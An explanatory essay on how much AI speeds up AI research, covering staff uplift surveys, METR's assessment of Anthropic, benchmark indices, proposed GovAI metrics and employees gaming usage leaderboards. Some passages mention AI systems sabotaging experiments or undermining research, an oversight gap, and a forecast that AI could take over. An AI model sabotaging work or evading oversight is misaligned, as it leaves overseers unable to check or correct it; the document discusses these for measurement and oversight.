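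One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted this person as a no, which METR called a significant issue in its original review. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

The small sample was a lesser problem. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about 18% of the staff could plausibly disagree. A larger survey would narrow that range, but if it offered the same options, it still wouldn't show whether respondents thought the chance was 1% or 45%.

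METR's remaining objection would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the systems would not have replaced the researchers. But AI progress could still become much faster, and METR argues that this could bring the same dangers as full automation.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. A model that a company does not release has no record of public use, so an assessment of its risk has to depend more on a survey.

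### What Anthropic changed

METR wrote an updated version of its review, expecting Anthropic to make two corrections to the risk report. The first would make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the main question. The second would describe the improvements in scaffolding as "modest", a word that appeared in the survey but not in the report. These corrections make the account of the survey more accurate but do not strengthen the survey as evidence. METR also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either a "<1% chance" option or a free choice of percentage.

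The next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, had 18 respondents. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that one of them thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance of having one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, but this time it did not hold one.

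The surveys are easier to compare using the original answers. Before the follow-up, five of 16 people gave something other than the lowest answer for Opus 4.6. The equivalent figure for Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model, was about five of 18. With so few people, the question is too coarse to show even a large improvement between models.

Anthropic later published a fuller survey about Mythos Preview, which thezvi discusses in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Respondents thought that within three months the model would probably manage week-long tasks with a clear scope, and gave it nearly even odds on ambiguous ones, but most did not expect a full replacement. Asking about different parts of the job separately is an improvement because it shows which work people think is still out of reach.

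Anthropic also gave the survey less weight. It decided that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold mainly because of its own daily experience with the model, as judged by the official responsible for its safety policy. It also began to track its models' combined scores on many benchmarks, and found that they had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date it used to separate the two periods. To find out whether AI had caused this, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who said AI had not helped significantly. These interviews are self-reports too, but it is easier to remember whether a model contributed to a particular advance than to estimate a multiplier for all of one's work.

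### The fourfold estimate

*Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) summarises a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, whose reported productivity gain had grown from 20% to 50% in a year. They said that 27% of completed work would not have happened without Claude. If that work had no value, the 50% gain could shrink to as little as 10%.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. This result and those of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* don't form a reliable trend, because the questions differed. In the survey, staff chose from bands such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", while respondents to the March poll estimated their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction is useful, since it means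 respondents should leave out work they took on only because AI made it easy.

Anthropic finds the fourfold estimate plausible but expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and they may overestimate their gains. Developers in METR's first trial did so by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the estimate from 4 to about 2.7, though nobody knows whether researchers with much stronger tools overestimate by as much.

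Polling 130 people instead of 16 reduces the effect of a few unusual answers, but not of a mistake that most people share. Many people may make such a mistake when a model is new. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's essay about the poll suggests that they think first of the time-consuming tasks that the model has just made much faster, and have not yet noticed which slower tasks now hold them up.

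Anthropic followed up claims, made in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had overlooked.

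Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's essay that Anthropic had published the fourfold figure without explaining what it had asked, although it later released more detail. He thinks reasonably informed employees would put researcher uplift closer to 1.5 than 4. In February, the same month that staff reported a median gain of 100%, Dario Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20% in a podcast quoted in the comments on the essay. If he meant the company's overall AI progress, the corresponding researcher uplift in Greenblatt's model is about 1.4 to 1.6.

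### Asking about value instead of speed

In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR tried to ask a better question. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but using coding agents for only seven months.

METR separated speed from value because task substitution can inflate the speed figure for a whole week. If an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand, she gets through the week's work 3.9 times as fast, even if the website is worth no more than the work she would otherwise have done in those four hours.

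For value, METR told respondents to consider what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and asked three questions:

- How many months would they have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of themselves, without AI, would their team have to hire to replace them?
- What fraction of the value would they have produced without AI?

If AI had doubled someone's value, they should answer "two months" to one question and "one half" to another. When asked for a number of copies, they should answer slightly more than two, because several people working together lose time coordinating.

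The answers were only partly consistent. The medians implied value gains of 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed. The first and third questions should have given about the same gain but did not, and the number of copies was not clearly higher than the number of months. Respondents evidently found it hard to put a number on value. Still, the speed figure was well above all three value figures, as METR expected if people were using AI for extra, less valuable tasks.

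METR also asked the same question about three different years. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents gave all three estimates in early 2026, so the 2025 estimate depends on memory. That estimate is close to the gain in speed that developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed they had.

The growth in reported gains may be more reliable than the gains themselves. If people overestimated by a factor of 1.5 in both years, the true gains would be about 0.9x and 1.3x, but the rise between them would still be 54%. This holds only if the error stayed the same size, and it could easily have changed as people moved from autocomplete to agents. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether they report 2.5x in 2027. If they do, their answers would be consistent but not necessarily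 correct.

METR looked more closely at the seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and lacked the information to judge another two. The last person seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

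The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finished a long survey about AI may have stronger views on it than most. METR paid about 70% of participants, which may have attracted some less interested people.

### What to ask, and whom

Despite these problems, asking staff is the only way to get some of the information that logs lack. A transcript does not record an experiment that a researcher decided against because a chatbot pointed out a flaw, or an idea that she worked out on paper. Logs also do not show which tasks she would have dropped without AI. Even Kwa's estimate from merged code depends on what share of their time people say they used to spend coding.

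Staff reports of a model's weaknesses are probably more reliable than the multipliers they estimate. Staff named week-long ambiguous tasks as a weakness of both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A company can check that by giving a model such tasks, but there is no similar test for whether a researcher's work is twice or four times as valuable as it would have been without AI.

METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the people they oversee, since these respondents may be less biased about the value of their work. Redwood Research would prefer to survey employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample, and would like a third party to run the survey. Using a third party also helps at an AI company because employees there are judging their own company's product.

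Answers might also improve if they had consequences. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. METR suggests that future surveys actually take away some respondents' access for a month. Their employers could then see how much their output fell, although the people who depend most on AI might refuse to take part, as some did in METR's second trial.

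## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by an outsider to compare what a company's staff say about AI with how fast its models are improving. METR, which had access to Anthropic's records, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The doubling reflects every cause of faster progress, including hiring, so METR had to estimate AI's share separately.

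### What METR could see

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, as METR states in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

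METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models or ask to. It had to work from Anthropic's test scores, whereas it runs the models itself when it measures time horizons. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split. The check would probably not have changed the estimate of how fast the models were improving, but it could have shown whether the computing power used for safety was keeping up.

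Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. A reviewer can catch mistakes in an analysis but may not notice a question that somebody chose not to ask. METR's need for access is a more lasting problem, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

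Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. A finding of faster progress could please investors and alarm regulators, so it is unclear which result the company would have preferred.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could then disclose that something was missing and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic could veto publication of a smaller review two weeks earlier, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but the review drew only on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained less that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors.

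### One scale from many benchmarks

The main published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to compare models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a controls how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. A model has the same C on every benchmark, and this is its index score.

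On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, and models at 140, 150 and 160 would score 50%, 88% and 98%. Going from 150 to 160 raises the score by only ten percentage points, so when scores are near the top, a few faulty questions can hide a real improvement or create a false one. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

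Scores for single models are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the October version at 134.3, with an interval of 129.9 to 138.7 for the October version. That interval is twice as wide as the gain between the two versions, so estimating a trend takes many models.

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to Brinsa, this interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include.

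The result also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. A model that starts to solve the hardest tasks has improved a lot if those tasks are much harder than the rest, but only slightly if they are slightly harder. Fithian raised a similar problem with time horizons. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that its pace doubled.

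Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the combined trend and 1.9 might still be the better figure for Anthropic.

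METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team agreed with this judgement, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

### Why unreleased models matter

Anthropic's staff can use a model long before the public does, and the company never releases some models. A trend based on public releases therefore leaves out the most recent progress, which can distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

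Suppose the score of a company's best model had been rising by 10 points a year and stood at 150 in October 2025, then reached 160 in April 2026. Progress may have doubled to 20 points a year, or the company may have made its usual five points of progress in those six months and gained another five from a one-off change, such as a much larger model. In April, nobody could tell which had happened, but by October 2026 the score should reach 170 if progress has doubled and only 165 if the jump was a one-off.

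Anthropic's newer internal models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the public models could make that argument. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic safety report, to 1.9.

An unreleased model has no release date, so METR needed another way to date it. Brinsa reports that one of the most useful dates was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Mixing staff-access dates with release dates would distort the trend. For example, if staff usually get a model two months before the public, dating the older models by release and the newest by staff access would make twelve months of progress appear to take ten, so progress would look 20% faster.

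Anthropic employees use the unreleased models to build the next generation, so any help from these models affects the company's research before outsiders know the models exist.

### From a faster trend to a cause

METR first considered computing power, since Greenblatt estimates that larger training runs account for about a third of AI progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This conclusion does not cover the computing power used for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks explains much of the acceleration.

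Hiring may also explain the acceleration, and one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the research speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.7. If AI's share were only 50%, the speed-up would be 1.45. The uncertainty about the total pace matters more, because with AI's share held at 80%, the speed-up would be 1.24 if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before and 2.6 if it were three times as fast.

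The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. This is a plausible route to faster progress, but also a form of task substitution. People presumably skipped the experiments that looked least promising, so ten times as many experiments would produce less than ten times as many useful results. METR reports that AI working entirely by itself cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

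In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Neither the polls nor the eightfold increase in merged code that Anthropic reported in June measures how fast models improve.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers' uplift must nevertheless be much larger than two. Capabilities grow through both larger training runs and better methods. Suppose progress used to be three units a year, one from larger runs and two from better methods. To reach six units while larger runs still supply one, better methods have to supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If larger runs used to supply half the progress, the factor would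 be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the labour needed grows with the square of the speedup, so discovering methods 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the faster pace. Cotra tentatively estimates that the uplift needed today is 10, and she notes that this is close to the staff's answer of 12.

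The match is weaker support than it looks, because the required uplift depends heavily on the exponent for labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 2.5-fold increase in the output of new methods requires an uplift of 5.3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With the two other exponents he considers plausible, 0.7 and 0.3, the figures are 3.7 and 21 respectively. An emoji poll cannot show which exponent is right. Still, a true doubling would be hard to reconcile with the small researcher uplifts many people assumed earlier in the year.

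### What Anthropic redacted

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A table in the assessment describes the missing material in general terms, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, the reasons for the 80% guess are also missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but most of the support for this conclusion is missing too.

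Readers can compare scores for Anthropic's public models with other companies' results and with Epoch's separate index. But outsiders cannot test the unreleased models, and the public text does not give enough detail to work out how METR concluded that AI was the main cause of the faster trend. Although METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records, most of the evidence it could publish consists of benchmark results, which have the usual weaknesses. For example, if Anthropic had begun to train its models more heavily on benchmark-like tasks after October 2025, AECI would have risen faster even if research had not sped up.

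Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic cannot share some information, such as computing and training information, and presents access for evaluators as a substitute for publication. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and said that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to determine by how much.

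The company has a good reason to withhold this evidence. A detailed account of which methods produced the largest gains would help competitors and might speed up the whole field. But the same evidence best explains an acceleration, so if companies always withhold it, the public will see the weakest part of each case.

METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. METR describes that evidence as more informative, but says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same files might have reached a different number.

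Cotra had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic has since widened access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team now works in the company's offices on company computers, but that Anthropic can still require redactions. The article also cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who says that repeatable tests matter alongside access. One way to provide them would be to give a second evaluator access to the same redacted files. Mowshowitz favours a subpoena from Congress.

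### Just below two

As part of the assessment, METR also received a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about two than as below two.

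METR is right about this. The estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below 2, while reasonable choices in analysing AECI produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had no way to determine whether the true figure was above or below 2. The public sentence agreed with the company's best guess, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the figure was still well below 2.

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

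METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, so it can't be applied directly to this test. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a rate 20% above that average, progress would now be only about 1.6 times the policy's baseline. If AI was already speeding up research noticeably in 2025, the true baseline would be lower and the ratio higher. In addition, AECI measures well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. The condition about the cause is much easier to satisfy, because AI only has to be a plausible explanation.

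In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had also accepted the February report's conclusion, though it found the evidence in that report inadequate (METR, 2026).

Anthropic changed its position within about a week. In early November it wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra wrote on 6 November that, from her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

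The policy counts the threshold as met whether the doubling is observed or expected, but the basis affects what outsiders can check. An observed doubling should show up in benchmark scores, if imperfectly, while an expected one depends on forecasts, and Anthropic redacted the details of the forecasts METR saw.

### Reactions to the assessment

Many observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised that the result surprised them, because six weeks earlier Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5 times.

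Several forecasters then revised their predictions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project published a new forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause.

Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on AI's help growing faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is uncertain because, by her own estimate of the uplift, much of any increase goes into keeping the pace steady. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's records of who led each piece of work and projects that Claude will lead research by mid-2027. That date could move considerably if the Claude model that rated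 the work had used a slightly different threshold for "led".

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published five days after the assessment, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on open-ended tasks and on verifiable ones, where a program or a known answer can show whether the result is right. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

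METR's estimate covers only verifiable tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how the estimate relates to broader real-world ability. Some model-building work is also verifiable. A program can measure how well a model predicts text or how fast a training run goes, so AI could speed up that work while remaining poor at open-ended tasks. But someone still has to decide which capabilities are worth training and which surprising results to pursue. In METR's newer tests, models were still weaker at work requiring this kind of judgement. If that continues, faster experiments will give researchers more results to interpret and more choices to make, and the time this takes will increasingly limit their progress.

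## Company reporting, gaming and privacy

Anthropic gave METR access to its records for eleven weeks, but governments and most researchers have only the figures that AI companies choose to publish. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed 14 metrics that companies could track regularly. Companies would publish some and share others only with auditors or governments.

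### The GovAI metrics

Seven of the metrics come from experiments and surveys. Companies would report benchmark scores on research tasks, compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks, and calculate how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given score. They would test models for misaligned behaviour, and tell a model to sabotage an experiment to see whether their safeguards catch it. They would also run two surveys, one asking staff how much AI speeds up each kind of work and the other covering how AI contributed to major decisions, such as whether to start a training run.

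Three metrics cover staff and spending: the number, seniority and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power between uses; and computing costs as a share of research spending. Another covers how researchers spend their time.

The remaining three items a company would report concern oversight: the number of defects in AI-generated work, incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine real research, and what those systems may do without human approval. Chan and colleagues want this information because automation could widen the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the work needs and how much it gets. Agents may produce more work to check while the company employs fewer people who could check it.

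They also rate how easily a company could collect each metric and how sensitive the results would be. For example:

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | High | Low |
| Staff productivity survey | High | Low |
| Computing share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
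| AI's part in major decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Defects in AI work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Benchmark scores and staff estimates are the easiest measures to publish, but they are weak evidence of what AI does inside a company. Better evidence is harder to collect, reveals more sensitive information, or both.

### What a change in a metric would mean

The computing share of research spending is

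computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else, so computing makes up 60% of its spending. The next year it spends $500 million more on computing and the same amount on the rest, and computing's share rises to 73%. The rise reflects automation if the extra money pays for agents that write code and run experiments, but not if it pays for a larger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading this metric together with a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power, which would show how much goes to running models for its own staff. Price changes can also make the share misleading. If the price of computing halved in the first year, the share would fall from 60% to 43% even if agents did as much work as before.

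To measure how researchers spend their time, software would sort the activity on their screens into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If the share of time a typical researcher spent writing code fell from 45% to 10%, while the share she spent reviewing AI output rose from 5% to 35%, that would be strong evidence that AI had taken over much of the coding. But if reviewing then fell to 10%, the software could not show whether the AI had improved or she had stopped checking it. The software also would not record any thinking she does away from her desk.

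These records would still provide missing data, because Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift had to rely on people's own accounts of their time. Tracking that starts now would miss how researchers worked before AI, but it would show how their work changes from now on.

For the defects metric, a company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments. It would record what kind of human review each item received, any defects in it, how serious they were and when they were found. More defects at the same level of review would suggest that AI-generated work needs more checking.

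Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work is harder, because people review the risky changes first. Suppose agents write 700 routine changes, of which 2% have serious defects, and 300 risky ones, of which 20% do. Reviewers read only the risky ones and catch half the defects. Afterwards, 10% of the reviewed changes and 2% of the unreviewed ones still have defects, so it would look as if review made code worse. The company could make the comparison fair by sending a random selection of routine changes to reviewers and keeping the amount of testing fixed.

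Most of the metrics detect automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues add that a company could automate almost all its research and progress slowly because people still have to choose the direction. Automating that last step might barely change the metrics but greatly speed up the company's progress.

### Reports on internal use

The metrics would show trends, but not whether a particular model is safe to use inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report for that purpose. Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before any release, often with access to private code and training systems, and sometimes without the usual safety filters. For example, Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

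A company would write a report when it began using a model riskier than any it had released, for example because the model was more capable or had fewer safeguards. If the model invalidated the company's previous argument for safety, the company would have to provide a new one within 14 days. Otherwise the company would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up. Under these rules, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due around 10 March, four weeks before the public heard of the model.

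Each report would consider the means, motive and opportunity of a model that misbehaves by itself and of an employee who misuses one. Evidence about means would include the share of engineering tasks in the company's codebase that the model can solve, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. Evidence about opportunity would include how much AI-written code the company merges without human review.

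Delaney and colleagues also want companies to present the best arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any missing evidence. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether the company considered a test irrelevant or simply failed to run it.

The safety standard is a weak point because it depends on what other companies release. A company would have to argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk compared with AI that is already public. If a competitor released a more dangerous model, the standard would become easier to meet, even though the company's own model would be no safer.

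### How employees inflate the count

Many of these metrics depend on records that employees can influence. Their employers have recently given them reasons to do so by ranking or rewarding AI use.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete to be...* that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user's 281 billion was about 400 times the average for Meta's 85,000 employees and could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. Some employees kept agents working for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it, but Meta kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

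Amazon had a similar leaderboard for Kiro, its AI development platform. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had evidently told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several worried that managers watched it anyway.

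Amazon closed the leaderboard and told Fortune (2026) that it discouraged using token counts to measure developers' productivity. In October, however, a company memo called measures such as token use and code changes "deeply flawed" but said it was still appropriate for engineers to consider them, with care, when thinking about their careers. The memo's justification was that these measures have correlated well with results. Even if they have, the correlation may not last once people have a reason to inflate the numbers.

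The best evidence on how much gaming occurs comes from outside the technology industry. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month from April 2025. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of monthly pay. The requirement got more people to try the assistant. Only 14.8% had used it before, and another 40% first used it in the next two months. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeated, personal or unrelated to work. The study counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one, so it would have missed repeats with even one word changed.

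In July the company lowered the target to 100, but its branches adopted the change at different times, and 15 kept the old target until at least the end of the year. Gong and colleagues compared the branches and found that the lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries had hardly changed, which a manager who saw only the total would have missed.

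Monthly sales also rose by 7% among sales staff. The time saved is unlikely to explain this alone, since 29 queries at two minutes each take about an hour a month. Employees may have used the assistant better once they stopped filling a quota, or the branches that switched early may have improved for other reasons, although their sales had followed a similar trend beforehand.

Rewards can also distort the share of AI-written code. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) describes a Shenzhen internet company whose programmers must have AI generate more than 80% of their code or risk a lower quarterly rating. They post screenshots in a group chat to complain that the tracking system has counted AI code as handwritten. A rising share at such a company would partly reflect how well programmers had learned to satisfy the system.

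At an AI company, this kind of gaming would inflate the GovAI metrics. Agents that employees leave running for no purpose use computing power, so they would raise both internal use of models and the computing share of research spending, and an outsider would mistake the waste for more automation.

### How companies choose the definition

A company can report a convenient figure without cheating by choosing what to count. Suppose a research team finishes 1,000 tasks in a month. AI does 600 short ones that would each take a person half an hour, and people do the other 400, which take four and a quarter hours each. The company could tell investors that AI does 60% of the team's tasks and tell a regulator that people still do 85% of the work, and both statements would be true.

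Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results for marketing and recruitment, but think they might also understate automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic's answer on whether it had reached a doubling changed between its public risk report in August 2026 and its filing for investors in November. New evidence had appeared in between, so the change does not show that Anthropic adjusted its answer to its audience, though outsiders could not rule that out from the published figures.

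The companies' safety policies also define their automation thresholds differently. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's threshold in early 2026 was fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model that helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. With the same degree of automation, one company could therefore be past its threshold while another was still well short of its own.

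### Making the figures harder to game

Several measures are harder to game than one if they come from different kinds of records. If token use doubles while researchers spend their time as before and complete no more experiments, the extra tokens probably achieved little. Reporting commits and pull requests alongside token use would help less, because an agent doing pointless work can raise all three.

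Amazon's memo suggests that managers use the count to choose which teams to examine. They would look at teams in the bottom tenth for AI use to find out why it isn't helping them, and at teams in the top tenth to see whether they deliver more. The memo also suggests that engineers who find that AI does not help document the reasons. This is a better use of a flawed number than ranking people by it, but it works only if engineers believe that a low count will not harm them.

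Fixed definitions would limit companies' freedom to choose how they measure. Companies could state what counts as AI-written, which code and employees the figures cover, and which periods they compare. When a company changes its method, it could publish figures from both methods for a few months. This would have helped when Anthropic moved from pull requests to a new kind of change request in 2026. However, a fixed measure gives people more time to learn how to game it, so an auditor might add checks that staff do not know about in advance.

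Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data, for example through standardised staff surveys. An auditor could also check how the company had classified a random sample of changes. Outsiders can estimate some figures without access, such as headcount from LinkedIn profiles. Audits still depend on what a company lets auditors see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed.

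The most direct remedy against gaming by employees is to keep measurement separate from pay and promotion. This would also protect their privacy.

### What the records reveal about staff

A coding-agent transcript can contain a researcher's half-formed ideas, her mistakes, questions she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and anything personal she typed. Even without the text, time stamps show when she starts work, how often she stops and whether she was away for three months. Software that categorizes her screen activity could also read her private messages.

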